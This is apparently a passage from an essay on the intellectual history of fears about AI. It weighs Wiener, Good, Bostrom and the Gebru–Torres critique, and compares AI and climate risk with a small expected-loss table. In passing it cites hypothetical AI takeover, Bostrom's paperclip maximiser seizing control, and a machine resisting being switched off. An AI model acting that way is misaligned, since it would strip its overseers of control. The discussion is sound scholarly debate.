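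Gebru and Torres could reply that Wiener isn't a counterexample, because they set out to explain the race to build AGI and he wasn't taking part in one. That reply would be right, but it would limit what their thesis can show. People can trace the ambition to build such machines back to eugenics and still have a separate, older reason to fear them.

Good fits the genealogy much better. He wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine early, suggested breeding human geniuses in case machine intelligence stalled, and influenced Yudkowsky through Vinge. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical survey of speculation about AI, traces the idea of runaway AI from John von Neumann to Good, and then to Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge, who turned it into the singularity. This history of the idea is broadly right, and Wiener does not belong in it.

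Grba is very dismissive of Bostrom. He sees no reason to believe that a program with a fixed goal would make domination its "ultimate purpose". But Bostrom's paperclip machine takes over only as a means of making paperclips.

Grba is gentler with Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, the recent book closest to Wiener's argument. He finds it plausible that engineers might irreversibly entrust critical tasks to powerful systems without strong enough controls. But he objects that Russell assumes human interests don't conflict, when people disagree about what they want from machines. This objection doesn't weaken Wiener's warning, because his war machine could go wrong even if everybody in the country wanted the same thing.

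The critics could even claim Wiener as their own. Gebru and Torres argue that a system built to do anything is unsafe because nobody can design proper tests for it. Wiener advised checking a machine's purpose before starting it, which is hard if the machine is meant to do anything. Loi and colleagues want to hold companies accountable, and Wiener feared that people would use machines to avoid blame. His attack on factory owners who undervalue their workers is closer to AlgorithmWatch's programme than to Yudkowsky's.

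### Shortened quotations

Writers who want a dramatic history tend to make the early warnings sound alike. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a reprint of the Pessimists Archive article, says that Wiener warned of "humanity's destruction". The warnings it quotes are mostly about unemployment, bankrupt factories, machines that dominate their makers, and a military policy that costs a nation its survival. Only the last line of his 1949 essay, which says we can be "arrogant and die", comes close to predicting humanity's destruction. The article also includes the sentence about military policy among its quotations from that essay, although the sentence comes from his 1960 article.

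Exaggerating Wiener's warnings can serve sceptics as well as defenders. Freethink ends by saying that his prophecies didn't come true, and jokes that "this time — like last time — it is different". Sixty years of survival would count against him if he had predicted the end of humanity, but they hardly test his main warning, about machines too fast for people to stop in time.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener on "the catastrophe […] of the dominance of the machine", omitting the words "foreseen by Butler". *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Turing's prediction that machines will take control, but stops just before he mentions Butler's *Erewhon*. Neither cut changes the basic claim, but without Butler both men seem to be making a technical forecast, when they were partly responding to a satirist of the previous century.

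Tech Policy Press adds that Wiener thought machines might question human control and try to reverse it. His comparison of machines with the clever slave did not explain why they would do so.

Putting all the early writers on one list is a worse distortion. Turing spoke of humiliation, Weizenbaum thought judges should be human, and Wiener worried about jobs and nuclear war. Someone who sees only their names under a heading such as "early warnings about AI" could easily assume they all feared extinction. Good, who wrote in 1959 of "the extermination of the human race", is a much better example of that fear.

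### Historians of extinction

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, places the fear of machines within the longer history of thinking about human extinction. In *X-Risk* (2020), he argues that people discovered the idea of human extinction only in the Enlightenment. Earlier generations expected a religious apocalypse, in which the world would end by fulfilling its purpose, or assumed that nature would always produce creatures like us somewhere. To fear extinction, people had to realise that intelligent life could disappear and never return. On this account, Butler's 1863 letter and Bostrom's papers are part of a tradition that began long before the word "longtermism" existed.

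Torres's own history, *Human Extinction* (2023), is also long, but Torres puts more emphasis on sudden changes of mood. After the invention of nuclear weapons, people began to fear that humanity would destroy itself. Around the turn of the millennium, some writers came to believe that future technologies would be more dangerous than any before them. Wiener and Good wrote in the first period, which helps explain why nuclear war appears so often in the early warnings. Joy and Bostrom wrote in the second.

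Torres also distinguishes going extinct, in which people die, from being extinct, in which nobody exists. Someone can dread the first and be indifferent to the second. Torres is stating Alexander's position more carefully here, despite being one of longtermism's fiercest critics.

Torres is less careful in the conversation with Gebru, describing the people who worked on existential risk before 2017 as "longtermists before the word existed". If everyone who works on existential risk is a longtermist, then concern about it depends on longtermism by definition, and no historical evidence could show otherwise. Joy would be a longtermist too, even though he gave other reasons for his concern.

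### Does it matter where an idea came from?

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. It jokes that by this reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist. The objection is sound when the argument for an idea is stated openly, since whether a machine would resist being switched off, for example, doesn't depend on who first thought of it.

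Most people can't check the arguments about AI, so they rely partly on what researchers think. Ahmed and colleagues therefore have a point when they say that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. Suppose you give the danger a 10 percent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and you think a researcher is twice as likely to be alarmed if it is real as if it isn't. Five researchers who became alarmed independently would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to about 78 percent. If four of them took their opinion from the fifth, the odds would only double, and the chance would be about 18 percent.

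Defenders have a better reason to cite the early warnings than their age, because Wiener and Fredkin can't have got their worries from Yudkowsky and so count as partly independent sources. However, they knew nothing about today's machines, which makes their warnings weaker evidence.

Finding out that researchers copied one another should also only move our estimate of the danger back towards where it started. It isn't evidence that the danger is unreal, which critics can show only by examining the arguments themselves. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil do this in *AI going rogue?* (2025), which reviews the tacit assumptions behind existential risk from AI. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how society actually uses AI. If they are right, their criticism applies to Good's extermination scenario as much as to Bostrom's, whatever either man believed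 about the far future.

### Facts and values

Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is "about factual matters" and that the "philosophy doesn't really enter into it." In Brennan's view, people who expect AI to drive us extinct within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't expect this are more worried about climate change.

If we compare only the chances of extinction, AI is a greater danger than climate change, whether or not we count future lives. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10 percent, and Brennan quotes his estimate of one in a thousand for extinction from climate change. If we treat both figures as chances of extinction, AI is a hundred times more likely to cause it.

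But climate change can also kill people without causing extinction. Suppose that it would kill 200 million people now alive in this way, a number chosen only for illustration. The table gives the expected loss of life, including a second, lower estimate for AI.

| | AI, 10 percent risk | AI, 1 percent risk | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 8 billion people now alive | 800 million | 80 million | 208 million |
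| Counting 100 trillion future lives as well | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 100 billion |

At a 10 percent risk, AI is a bigger problem than climate change whether or not we count future lives. At 1 percent, climate change is worse for people now alive, but AI is ten times worse if we count future lives. So two people could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about which problem should come first.

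Brennan also points out that most victims of climate change haven't been born yet, so ordinary views about it already give some weight to future people. Critics who want to cut emissions for the sake of the next century can't consistently object to all concern for the unborn. They can still object to letting trillions of possible lives outweigh the rights of people today. Loi and colleagues make this objection when they insist that human dignity can't be added up.

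Other disagreements are purely about values. Better forecasts wouldn't settle whether a galaxy full of posthumans would be wonderful or a nightmare. Yet people who disagree about that might support the same policy. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and Torres supports a moratorium that might be permanent.
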